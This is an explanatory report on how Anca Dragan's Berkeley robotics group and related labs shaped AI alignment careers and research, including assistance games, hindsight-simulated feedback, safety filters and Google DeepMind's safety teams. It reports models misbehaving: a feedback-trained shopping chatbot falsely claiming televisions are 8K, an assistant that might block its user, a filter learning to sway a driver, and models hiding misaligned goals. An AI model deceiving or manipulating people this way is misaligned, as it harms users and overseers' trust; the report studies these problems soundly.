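Dragan opened her 2023 talk by announcing that she was taking leave from Berkeley to become director for AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. She had worked on alignment there for eight years, but with AI systems becoming more capable, she had decided to contribute in industry as well. She said the job covered current generative AI and several generations after it, and that she would work closely with the company's responsibility staff. Google was also expanding its safety and alignment group in the San Francisco Bay Area, where she would be based, and she invited people to contact her about joining.

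Dragan introduced Hadfield-Menell and Fisac, who were in the audience, as former students who now ran their own alignment groups. Interactive robotics laboratories may have led students into alignment by teaching them to ask what people want, a question the students then took to AI safety. Judging whether they would have gone into alignment anyway requires knowing who trained whom, what drew them to the field, and where the less famous students went.

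### Who trained whom

In a biography written after her move, Dragan says she is proudest of her former students, who became professors at MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Princeton or went to DeepMind, Waymo and Meta. The Stanford professor is presumably Sadigh. Dragan was on her doctoral committee, and professors often call people they have mentored their students. But counting Sadigh as a product of the InterACT lab would give the lab too much credit, because her formal advisers were Sanjit Seshia and Shankar Sastry. She finished her doctorate in 2017, only two years after Dragan joined the faculty, so she had probably begun it before the lab existed.

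Bobu is a clearer case, because her CV names Dragan as her only doctoral adviser. Hadfield-Menell had three advisers. In the Future of Life Institute's 2018 podcast interview *AIAP*, the host introduces him as a student of Dragan, Russell and Pieter Abbeel, the co-inventor of apprenticeship learning. Bıyık did his doctorate in Sadigh's laboratory, so he belongs to the Stanford group.

| Person | Doctorate and supervision | Doctoral work | Posts since |
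|---|---|---|---|
| Anca Dragan | Carnegie Mellon, 2015; Srinivasa | Legible robot motion | Professor at Berkeley from 2015; director for AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, announced December 2023 |
| Rohin Shah | Berkeley, 2020; joined CHAI in his fourth year | Program synthesis, then AI that learns to assist people | Research scientist at DeepMind; head of AGI safety and alignment there by December 2025 |
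| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Berkeley; Dragan, Abbeel and Russell | Value alignment | Professor at MIT, with his own alignment group by December 2023 |
| Dorsa Sadigh | Berkeley, 2017; Seshia and Sastry | Safe and interactive autonomy | Professor at Stanford; associate professor in 2026 |
| Jaime Fisac | Berkeley; Dragan calls him her student | Predicting how people move | Professor at Princeton, with his own alignment group by December 2023 |
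| Andrea Bajcsy | Berkeley; probably the Carnegie Mellon professor Dragan counts as a student | Learning from physical corrections | Leads the Intent Lab at Carnegie Mellon |
| Andreea Bobu | Berkeley, 2023; Dragan | Aligning robots' representations with people's | Boston Dynamics AI Institute, 2023–2024; assistant professor at MIT from autumn 2024 |
| Erdem Bıyık | Stanford, 2022; Sadigh | Learning from comparisons | Assistant professor at the University of Southern California from 2023 |

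Many others wrote papers with these people. Daniel Brown, a frequent co-author of Bobu and Dragan, was teaching a course on human-AI alignment at the University of Utah by 2022, when Bobu spoke to his class. Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll, Cassidy Laidlaw and Lawrence Chan also worked on these questions at Berkeley. Their papers list their co-authors, but not their supervisors or where they went next, so they are not in the table.

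Researchers also moved between the laboratories. Dylan Losey worked on physical corrections with Bajcsy at Berkeley, then spent a year as a postdoctoral researcher in Sadigh's group before becoming a professor at Virginia Tech. Jerry He was a master's student with Sadigh before he moved to Berkeley, where he and Dragan developed the method that proposes new situations to a reward designer. Such moves often make it hard to credit one laboratory with a researcher's training.

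### How two of them came to alignment

Shah began his doctorate in 2014, according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah*, working on program synthesis rather than robotics. Program synthesis means getting a computer to write a program from a description of what it should do. By his fourth year he had come to believe that making AI safe and aligned mattered a great deal, and he moved to CHAI, so his concern about AI came before his research on learning from people. While at Berkeley he also wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, a weekly summary of work in the field.

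In *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, a transcript of his interview with Wiblin, Shah describes the arguments that first worried him, neither of which depends on robots. People might be unable to oversee AI systems smarter than themselves or follow the systems' reasoning, and might have to rely on other AI systems to check it. Wiblin dates Shah's involvement to 2017 and describes him as one of the more influential people to come out of the AGI safety community.

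After his doctorate, Shah joined DeepMind as a research scientist on its technical AGI safety team, which he later led. He was there well before Dragan announced her move, so he didn't follow her. His research at Berkeley, such as inferring preferences from a tidy room, may well have helped him get the job, but he had decided to work on safety before he did that research.

Hadfield-Menell started in robotics, at the end of his undergraduate degree and the beginning of his doctorate. He says in the Future of Life Institute interview that, towards the end of his first year, his adviser returned from a sabbatical and began talking about value alignment and existential risk. About a year later he made alignment his main subject.

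Hadfield-Menell doesn't name the adviser, but it was almost certainly Russell. He was in his fifth year in 2018, so his first year ended around 2014, when Russell was on sabbatical in Paris. Dragan didn't join the Berkeley faculty until 2015. Hadfield-Menell, the student most closely associated with assistance games, therefore began thinking about alignment before the InterACT lab existed, though he committed to it at about the time Dragan arrived.

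Hadfield-Menell and Russell saw wrong objectives as partly "a bug in the theory", and Hadfield-Menell does not describe the problem mainly as one about robots. He thought that taking the reward function as given had been a reasonable way to make progress, but that it had stopped researchers from noticing how important it is to get the objective right. He and Russell began by asking what an AI system would look like if it did the right thing at least in theory, which led them to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

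Shortly before he started at MIT, Dylan Hadfield-Menell was drawing his examples from well beyond robotics. In Imbue's interview *Dylan Hadfield-Menell, UC Berkeley/MIT*, he discusses content recommendation, clickbait and the pay of chief executives. The interview centres on a 2020 paper about a system that optimises a fixed stand-in for what its user wants. The user benefits at first, but further optimisation sacrifices whatever the stand-in leaves out, and the user ends up worse off. A video site that maximises clicks might first suggest more interesting videos and later fill the page with misleading headlines. The paper's remedy is to let the user update the objective often enough that each round of optimisation is still an improvement.

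Dragan's reasons were different. In a Future of Life Institute profile from her time as an associate professor, she said she was "highly skeptical" that progress in AI would soon lead to general AI. She was worried because existing methods gave designers no way to avoid negative side effects, which could be catastrophic for society even if the AI was a capable but narrow tool. This concern follows much more directly from robotics. For example, a car can cause harm without being smarter than people if it drives aggressively because its designer forgot about other drivers.

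Robotics, Bostrom's book and AlphaGo all influenced Dragan. Before moving to Google DeepMind, she had advised Waymo for years. According to a biography from when she was an assistant professor, she worked with the Waymo team responsible for predicting what other road users would do and planning the car's response.

### The posts at Google DeepMind

According to an AI-generated summary of her 2025 lecture, Dragan was co-leading post-training for Gemini, but this is hard to confirm. Post-training is the stage after a model has learned from a very large amount of text, when developers shape how it responds, including through RLHF. If the summary is right, she was helping to run the process that makes Gemini useful to customers as well as the work on making it safe.

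The official abstract of Dragan's lecture doesn't mention such a role, only that her experience is helping as "we work to make Gemini a useful and safe collaborator for humanity". The credits of *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on that year's models, don't settle the question, because Google lists the contributors in random order and says more than 3,000 people took part. In her biography, Dragan says she leads several teams responsible for the safety of current Gemini models and for preparing for more capable ones. Some of that work could easily overlap with post-training, but she doesn't claim to co-lead post-training, and the summary alone is weak evidence that she did.

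It is also unclear whether Dragan and Shah still had the same jobs in October 2026. Neither appears to have announced a departure. Undated profiles on the website of FAR.AI, which runs alignment workshops, list Dragan as director for AI safety and alignment and Shah as lead of the AGI safety and alignment team (*Rohin Shah*). The last firm dates are July 2025 for Dragan's lecture and, according to Wiblin, 4 December 2025 for Shah's interview.

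Google has since reorganised the company around them. On 5 August 2026, *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) announced changes to the leadership of Google DeepMind. Demis Hassabis stepped down as its chief executive to become its chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously chief technology officer, took charge as a senior vice president reporting to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (Axios, *Google's AI leadership shuffle*).

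Three DeepMind engineers saw this as a shift of power from London to Google's headquarters in California, according to Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling of Google's DeepMind*. A Google spokesperson disputed this and said DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy. The change gives the people in charge of safety new leadership at a company trying to move faster. Pichai told staff that Google had to work faster, and Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed several release dates. None of this shows that Dragan's or Shah's responsibilities changed.

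A change reported later in August sounds closer to their work. According to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026), Google planned to move a responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to the part of the company that handles lobbying and public policy in early September. Some staff worried that the team would become less independent and less able to identify risks in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* adds that they also feared losing access.

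DIGITIMES called this group the "AI safety team" in its headline, so it is easy to confuse with Dragan's or Shah's team. In 2023, however, Dragan described the responsibility staff as people she would collaborate with, not as part of her own organisation. If the move went ahead as reported, the responsibility staff now work in another part of Google, but Dragan and Shah did not necessarily move with them.

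Josh Engels also left Shah's AGI safety team. He announced in mid-September that he had left three weeks earlier to join METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. The Indian Express (2026) reports that he had enjoyed his work at DeepMind and had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. He left because he thought there was a "terrifying chance" of immense harm within five years, and wanted to study whether researchers were on track to solve alignment. Nolan writes that Alex Turner had resigned from DeepMind's AI safety team in June over Google's agreement to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks. Turner left before the reorganisation and Engels gave a different reason for leaving, so neither departure shows how the reorganisation affected the safety teams.

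### Where the other students went

Dragan, Shah and Hadfield-Menell are well known partly because they ended up in alignment, so their careers don't show how often people from these laboratories did. Lists of former members are a better guide. Stanford ILIAD's *People* gives the next post of 13 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers who left Sadigh's group, and the CMU Intent Lab gives the next post of two of Bajcsy's doctoral students.

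Stanford IRIS Lab's *Lab Members* lists 16 former doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. IRIS is Chelsea Finn's robot-learning laboratory. If studying people's wishes leads researchers to join companies that build large AI models, a larger share of researchers from Sadigh's group than from Finn's should join them.

| Next or listed post | Sadigh's group | Bajcsy's group | Finn's group |
|---|---|---|---|
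| Google, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| University | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Robotics or vehicles | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Something else, or no post given | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 13 | 2 | 16 |

The share is 31% for both Stanford groups. These numbers are small, but large AI companies seem to have been hiring good machine-learning researchers in general, and a background in human-robot interaction seems to have made no special difference.

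The jobs at these companies may not be in safety either. Minae Kwon and Andy Shih went from Sadigh's group to Anthropic, and Priya Sundaresan and Shuang Li went to Google DeepMind. ILIAD gives a title only for Li, who became a senior research scientist, so anywhere from none to all four of them could have gone into safety. Google DeepMind also does robotics, which would be a more obvious next step for someone with their training.

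Of the rest of the group, three joined robotics companies or research institutes, two went into finance and one went to Cursor, which makes software for programmers. Both of Bajcsy's students went to work on self-driving vehicles, one at Nuro and the other, Ran Tian, at NVIDIA. Tian had written a thesis called *Towards Safe & Aligned Embodied AI in the Era of Robotics Foundation Models*. A roboticist can therefore work on alignment in Dragan's sense, getting machines to do what people want, without moving to language models.

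Some of the people who changed how language models are trained came from Finn's group, although the group did not focus on how AI systems learn what people want. Rafael Rafailov and Archit Sharma co-wrote the paper that introduced direct preference optimisation. Rafailov later joined the AI company Thinking Machines, and Sharma joined Google DeepMind.

Of the eight people in the first table, two went into safety work at a frontier AI company, meaning one that builds the most capable models. The other six became professors. Dragan says that two of them, Hadfield-Menell and Fisac, lead alignment groups. Judging by his course at Utah, Brown could reasonably count as a third academic working on alignment, but Bobu describes her field as algorithmic human-robot interaction.

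Only two people took this path, but both reached senior positions at the same company. A director can hire people and can influence far more research than a newly hired scientist can. Dragan began recruiting in the same minute that she announced her new job.

Google DeepMind has two leaders from the Berkeley group, but human-robot interaction does not seem to be a common route into safety leadership at OpenAI or Anthropic. Speakers at the San Diego Alignment Workshop in December 2025 included Alex Beutel and Johannes Heidecke of OpenAI and Samuel Bowman of Anthropic. None of them is on the lists of former members of Sadigh's, Bajcsy's or Finn's groups. Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, who helped develop RLHF, are not on those lists either. These five people are too few to represent the safety staff of two companies.

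### Why Berkeley?

Nobody from the two Stanford groups is known to have reached a position in safety comparable to those of the Berkeley researchers. One obvious difference is that Berkeley had Russell, and later CHAI. When Shah decided to change subject halfway through his doctorate, Berkeley had a research centre devoted to the problem that worried him. Hadfield-Menell turned to alignment because an adviser, almost certainly Russell, came back talking about it. Both cases support the idea that a senior researcher with a clear mission drew people in.

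CHAI's funding is a less convincing explanation. Hadfield-Menell became interested in alignment around 2014 and made it his main subject about a year later, before CHAI opened in 2016, so the centre's funding can't be what changed his mind. Money from Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute presumably made it easier for the group to keep working on a subject that few other funders cared about. For students who arrived later, a funded place in an established centre may have mattered more.

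Another possible influence is effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and often regard AI as one of the most important risks. Open Philanthropy has close links to it. The movement fits Shah's route better than the others', since he became worried through general arguments about very capable AI, which circulated widely among effective altruists. However, people can believe those arguments without belonging to the movement, and Shah told Wiblin that they show catastrophic misalignment is plausible but not that it is the default outcome. Dragan's doubts about general AI and her concern about narrow tools fit the movement's usual reasoning less well.

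Location can explain only part of what happened. Living in the Bay Area made it practical for Dragan to advise Waymo and later lead a group at Google without moving. But Stanford is also in the Bay Area, even closer to Google's headquarters. Its graduates easily got jobs at AI companies, but none clearly went into safety. Hadfield-Menell, Fisac, Bajcsy and Bobu all left California for universities in the eastern United States.

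Neither Shah nor Hadfield-Menell was already worried about AI when he came to Berkeley, so their careers don't support the explanation that Berkeley simply attracted students who were. Shah came to work on program synthesis, became worried about AI while he was there, and chose CHAI because of that concern. Later students may have been much more likely to arrive already worried, once CHAI was well known and applicants could choose it for its mission. The early careers can't show how much more likely, and finding out would require asking later students what they believed when they applied.

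Robotics played a smaller role in these routes than Dragan's announcement might suggest. Shah would probably have worked on AI safety even if Berkeley had had no robots, and Russell would probably still have persuaded Hadfield-Menell. Working with Dragan influenced which problems the two studied and gave them methods to use. Robotics best explains Dragan's own career, since she had spent years watching machines optimise the wrong thing before she took responsibility for Gemini's safety.

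## 2024–2026: university groups turn to language models and AI assistants

By 2024, the Berkeley group and the university groups led by Fisac, Bajcsy and Hadfield-Menell were applying ideas from robotics to chatbots and software agents. Much of this work starts from the same objection to RLHF, which is that raters usually judge an answer right after reading it. Their ratings therefore can't reflect what happens once someone acts on the answer, or what that person was trying to achieve over a longer period.

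### Helping someone build a house

Researchers had solved assistance games mostly in small grid worlds with about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Russell and Dragan, moved these games to Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks.

Only the person sees the plan of the house. Both can place and break blocks in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, and they share a reward of +1 for each correct change and −1 for each wrong one. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, far too many for the assistant to keep a separate probability for each.

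The group first tried PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning algorithm that developers also use for RLHF. If a block is right with probability p, the average reward for placing it is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. An assistant that knows little about the house might be right 30% of the time and lose 0.4 per block, so PPO learned to build almost nothing. After a lot of tuning, the best PPO assistant built 7% of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded that version only for the blocks it placed itself, and warned that this could be dangerous because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from placing blocks first.

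Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from choosing what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess by simulating possible moves and their results. AlphaZero needs to know the rules and the score, but the building assistant knows neither which blocks are right nor what the person will do next. Its neural network therefore estimates four things from the history of the game:

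- which type of block belongs at each position
- what the person will do next
- which of its own actions look promising
- how much reward is still to come.

The assistant then uses these estimates to search. In each simulation, it tries the action with the highest value of

Q(a) + c × π(a) × √N / (1 + N(a)).

Q(a) is the average result of action a so far, π(a) is the network's initial preference for it, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries. The constant c sets how much the search explores. Suppose c = 1 and the search has made nine tries. Eight were roof blocks, with an average result of 0.6 and an initial preference of 0.5, so the score for a roof block is 0.6 + 0.5 × 3/9 = 0.77. One was digging, with a result of 0.5 and an initial preference of 0.3, so its score is 0.5 + 0.3 × 3/2 = 0.95. Digging scores higher because it has been tried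 only once, so the search tries it next.

For each simulated action, the search samples the person's response from its predictions of what they will do, and averages the reward over its predictions of the house. A brick with a 70% chance of being right therefore counts as 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. During training, the program can check both kinds of prediction against the person's real actions and the real plan.

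With a simulated person, the assistant built 27% of houses it had never seen, and the person's actions fell from 200 to 158. It did just as well when the researchers switched off the search after training, so the search mattered mainly for learning.

### Which simulated person to train with

The assistant needs a huge number of practice games, so it has to practise with a model of a person. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions by five people and compared several models with them:

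| Model of the person | Error in predicting actions | House finished after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, roughly noisily rational | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation of the recordings | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation combined with search | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The two models that only maximised reward built much faster than people and predicted them badly. Assistants trained with them also did worst when paired with the other models. Imitation predicted people best, but its small mistakes added up until it fell far behind. Combining imitation with search produced the most useful partner. The noisily rational model, which these laboratories had used since the early robot experiments, was therefore a poor choice here.

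The group then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained more like today's language models. One learned to predict what a person would do next, like coding tools that complete a programmer's text. The other also learned to imitate an expert human assistant. With the best simulated person, each built less than 3% of the house, while AssistanceZero built 26%.

Sixteen participants each built one house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an experienced player. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7 and the experienced player's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed that when they broke one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero broke other wrong ones by itself.

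However, none of these comparisons included RLHF, which assistance games are supposed to replace. Laidlaw and colleagues thought raters would find it too hard to say whether, for instance, a step left was better than a step up. The study shows that an assistance game can beat imitation in a world with a clear goal and a simple score.

The paper only sketches a plan for language models. The actions would be messages, the goals would be written task descriptions, one language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. For programming, the goal could be a set of tests, some of them hidden from the user, so the assistant would gain by finding bugs the user had missed. An assistant that fooled the simulated user would still get a low score from the judge, unless it learned to fool the judge too. The simulated user would also have to resemble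 real users, which was hard even in Minecraft. No frontier laboratory is known to train its assistants this way.

### Rating advice after its consequences

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a customer who asks a shopping chatbot for a television with 8K resolution. None of the three on offer has it, but a chatbot trained on immediate ratings claims that two do. Fisac's group at Princeton wanted to know why training would produce such an answer.

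Suppose a customer wants an 8K television. Buying one is worth 1 to them, buying a television that isn't 8K is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. The seller doesn't give the resolution of one model, and there is a 20% chance that it is 8K. If the chatbot admits this, the customer buys nothing. If it makes the customer 90% sure that the model is 8K, they buy it. Straight after the conversation, they expect the purchase to be worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, but on average it is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6.

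An immediate rating reflects the 0.8, so training on such ratings favours the false assurance over the honest answer. A rating given after the television arrives reflects the −0.6, so training on those ratings favours the honest answer. The evaluators who couldn't see the broken glass lacked information about what had already happened, whereas the customer has to predict the future, and the chatbot can influence that prediction.

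Developers can't wait for deliveries during training, and they shouldn't let people make bad purchases just to collect ratings. In RLHS (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), a language model simulates what the customer does and then finds out, before an evaluator rates the conversation. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on the chatbot's claims. If the simulation wrongly gave the television a 60% chance of being 8K, a sale would score 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the chatbot could learn to give bad advice. But the chatbot couldn't raise that score by exaggerating further.

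The simulation also has to look far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues proved that when it covers N future steps, the estimated difference in value between two chatbots is wrong by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor. If γ = 0.9 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, this limit is 3.1 for 10 steps and 0.05 for 50. The proof assumes that the simulated steps themselves are accurate, which is harder to achieve for the fiftieth step than for the first.

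The researchers fine-tuned two of Meta's small, open Llama models on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. A larger Llama model played the customer, simulated the outcomes and gave the ratings. The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons for each task. They scored a purchase −1 if it didn't meet the customer's requirement. Otherwise, the score was the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid.

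After training with PPO on immediate ratings, one model averaged 0.97 for satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1, while the real value to customers averaged −0.71. Simulated hindsight raised the real value to 0.18. It was still 0.12 when the small model simulated the outcomes itself, so the method didn't depend on a much stronger simulator. Training on hindsight in the shopping task alone also improved results on general tests of truthfulness. On one set of tests for made-up information, average accuracy was 44% before fine-tuning, 43% after training on immediate ratings and 50% after training on hindsight.

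All the training feedback came from a language model, so the group also ran a study with 200 people:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received nearly the same immediate ratings, although one misled people into purchases they regretted. A company relying on such ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one.

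The participants read pre-generated chatbot answers, and each had a stated requirement that the purchase either met or didn't. The consequences of advice about a career or an illness take longer to appear and are harder to attribute, and Liang and colleagues acknowledged that a simple simulation may not be enough in such cases. No frontier laboratory is known to use RLHS.

### A safe set and a filter

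RLHS still trains a model to do well on average. Bajcsy and Fisac argued that an AI system should treat some human needs, such as avoiding injury or financial ruin, as constraints it can never violate. In their example, a child asks a chatbot how to make popcorn. "Take a bowl" sounds harmless, but the child may take a metal one and put it in the microwave, so the chatbot should say at the start that the bowl must be microwave-safe.

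Control engineers have long dealt with actions that cause no harm now but make harm unavoidable later, as when a car speeds towards a traffic jam. They begin with a *failure set*, which contains every state that must never occur. The *safe set* contains every state from which some policy can avoid failure for ever. Bajcsy and Fisac extended this to an AI system and a person by defining the value

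V(z) = max over AI policies, min over the person's behaviour, min over time of ℓ(z).

Here z is the system's internal representation of the situation. ℓ measures the distance to failure, with negative values inside the failure set. V is the closest the system would come to failure if it did its best and the person did the worst that the designers consider possible. A state is in the safe set if V is at least 0.

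For example, a shopping agent has a cart with items costing $30, $20, $15, $15, $5 and $5, which add up to $90. It must not check out with more than $50, and it has time to remove two items. Removing the $30 and $20 items leaves $40, so the cart is in the safe set, with a margin of $10. If the agent removes a $5 item first, it can then get the total no lower than $55, by removing the $30 item. Removing the $5 item therefore takes the cart out of the safe set, even though it lowers the total.

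A *safety filter* prevents this without choosing all the agent's actions. It has a fallback policy whose only objective is safety, a monitor that predicts whether the fallback could still avoid failure after the agent's proposed action, and a rule for intervening. Here the monitor predicts that no fallback could avoid failure once the $5 item is removed, so the filter removes the $30 item instead. It would let the agent remove the $20 item first, because removing the $30 item next would still leave $40.

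Bajcsy and Fisac proved that a filtered system never enters the failure set, under these conditions:

- The system starts in a state from which the fallback can keep it safe.
- The monitor correctly predicts whether the fallback would succeed.
- The person's behaviour stays within the range that the designers allowed for.
- The system's model of the situation is accurate and recognises every real failure.

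The fallback doesn't have to be the best one, but a poor fallback makes the filter intervene more often. Deciding which human behaviour to allow for is harder. If the designers assume that the child might do anything, no advice about microwaves is safe. If they assume that the child follows instructions, mentioning the right kind of bowl is enough, but the guarantee doesn't cover a child who ignores the advice. Since a neural network has to learn most of these parts, Bajcsy and Fisac expected only statistical assurances in the foreseeable future.

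### From robot arms to language-model agents

Bajcsy's laboratory first removed the need to describe every hazard by hand. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), a robot used camera images and examples of failure to learn a *world model*, which predicts what will happen next. The safety filter used that model's internal representation to keep a real arm from spilling the contents of a bag. Such a filter depends on the world model's predictions, which can be wrong in situations unlike the training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) addressed this problem. *AnySafe* (2025) let users change what counts as a failure while the robot is running.

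Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, applied the idea to language-model agents, with Bajcsy and Fisac as joint advisers. Most existing guardrails block model outputs that they classify as harmful. But if a language model is steering a car towards an obstacle, refusing to answer doesn't stop the car. Their filter, ReGuard, is a language model with 1 billion parameters that learns both when to intervene and what to do instead.

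Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards, which would let a good stretch of driving make up for a crash. If the distances to failure along a drive are 5, 3, −1 and 4, they add up to 11, but the car has crashed. ReGuard therefore learns from the smallest distance, in this case −1. It learned to steer a simulated car from a written description of the road:

| System steering the car | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
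|---|---|---|
| Filter that sees the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The general models were not trained for this task, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so the gap may be smaller now. In a simulated shop, ReGuard and GPT-4o each got the cart under budget in seven of eight cases. Pandya and colleagues suggested that large models may already handle problems that are common in their training text. If so, filters would be most useful in situations that people rarely write about.

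ReGuard's monitor also recognised only 56% of the driving actions that its fallback couldn't recover from. It overestimated its ability to rescue the car, so it didn't meet the theorem's second condition. It still helped in practice, but its results are not a guarantee. Training it requires a simulator that reports real outcomes and a fixed definition of failure, and many tasks for software agents have neither. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) tries to limit the risk of irreversible harm without a simulator, using logs of an agent's past actions instead. In one test, a filter built from a scripted agent's logs was applied to three open language models.

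### An outside test of what filters can see

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, studied a weakness that better training of the monitor can't fix. A filter can use only the information that the world model keeps. In their task, a ball has to get past a block, and the same push can be safe or unsafe depending on where the block is. If the world model doesn't keep the block's position, the filter has to treat both cases alike.

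They grouped recorded actions that look similar to the filter and measured the *overlap*, the share of safe actions that are in a group with at least one unsafe action. If 30 of 100 safe actions are in such groups, a filter that makes one decision per group must block those 30 to block everything unsafe.

Mootz and colleagues then set each filter's threshold by *conformal calibration*. The filter gives every action a danger score. For a target of 5%, using 99 unsafe actions that were not used to train the filter, the threshold is the fifth-lowest of their scores, and the filter blocks any action that scores at or above it. A new unsafe action then has at most a 5% chance of getting through. They compared three designs at the same target level. The design with a separate network trained only to recognise danger had the lowest overlap, blocked the fewest safe actions and reached the most goals.

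This guarantee requires new dangers to come from the same distribution as the 99 examples. An updated language-model agent could break that condition by proposing unsafe actions of a different kind. The 5% also applies to each unsafe proposal separately. If an agent makes 20 and each has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is 64%. No frontier laboratory is known to protect its language models with a filter of this kind.

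### When raters disagree, or change

In another test, ReGuard advised a simulated driver instead of steering. It received the correct action and only had to put it into words. Its interventions raised the success rate from 45% to 64% with an ordinary driver, and from 26% to 42% with one who responded only to urgent warnings. For the second driver, ReGuard learned to stress the danger and write the instruction in capital letters. Such emphasis is helpful when the danger is real, but it also shows that a system trained on outcomes can learn how to influence a particular person.

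RLHF has a simpler problem when raters want different things. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell studied *hidden context*, their term for information that affects people's judgements but that the reward model never receives. Suppose half the raters judge answers by helpfulness and the other half by harmfulness. A cautious answer is worth 1 to everyone. A detailed answer to a risky question is worth 6 to the first half and −4 to the second. The raters split evenly between the two answers, so an ordinary reward model gives both the same score.

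Their method estimates a range of possible values for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range suggests hidden context, and developers can train the language model to avoid answers that might be very bad. In the example, the model would choose the cautious answer, whose worst case is 1 rather than −4. The planner that kept a robot out of the lava used the same kind of caution. But an even split can also mean that everyone is indifferent, and the paper did not establish when the method can estimate the range accurately. The paper also linked hidden context to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give answers it was trained to refuse.

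*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), by Micah Carroll and others, drops the assumption, shared by all the other methods, that a person's wishes stay the same. In Carroll's framework, those wishes can change and the AI system's actions can affect them, so the same event can be good by a person's earlier standards and bad by their later ones.

Suppose someone values an evening of ordinary news at 5 and an evening of angry videos at 1. After a recommendation system shows them angry videos for a month, they value the videos at 8 and the news at 2. The system has made their evenings worse by their original standards but better by their new ones. Always judging the system by their current wishes would reward it for causing this change.

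Judging everything by a person's original standards can rule out changes that most people would welcome. Someone who would rather watch television than practise the piano may come to love playing after a month of lessons. The numbers for that person could be the same as in the previous example, so a rule based only on the numbers can't distinguish the two cases. The paper compared eight definitions of alignment and found that each one either could fail to prevent undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical.

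Simulated hindsight doesn't solve this problem, because the viewer who has come to enjoy angry videos would report no regret. A safety filter could rule out particular changes, but somebody would first have to decide which changes are harmful. No frontier laboratory is known to use distributional preference learning or Carroll's framework to train its models.

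## 2023–2026: robotics ideas in Google DeepMind's safety work

The university groups' ways of thinking may have carried over to Google DeepMind more than their methods did, because Dragan and Shah moved there themselves. In the abstract for her July 2025 lecture at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, Dragan describes her career as an effort to move losses down and rewards up, first for a robot arm, then for virtual assistants and self-driving cars, and now for Gemini.

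Dragan doesn't say there which lessons from robotics were useful for Gemini. Her undated abstract *Lessons from aligning robots to human preferences*, apparently written before her move, is more specific and more cautious. It attributes the faults in language models' learned rewards partly to misread human feedback and partly to irrelevant variables that are easier to learn, and proposes to discuss how lessons from robotics "might transfer".

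Two later documents help show what did transfer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan. Shah is the first of its 30 authors and Dragan the last. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes what Shah's team has done since 2024.

### A model that knows about the house of cards

Early on, Dragan feared that a robot wouldn't know that a house of cards mattered. By October 2024 she feared that a model could predict what people would object to, but that developers would train it to pursue a reward learned from human feedback rather than to act on those predictions. If the reward is wrong, the model's understanding of people doesn't correct it, and may even help the model hide what it is doing.

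Dragan called this "optimized misalignment". In her account, developers infer a goal that isn't quite what people want, then deploy a system that pursues it very well, and the system changes the world in ways people don't want. She thought developers were already inferring wrong goals in 2024, but that the damage was small because models couldn't do much yet and pursued goals badly in unfamiliar situations.

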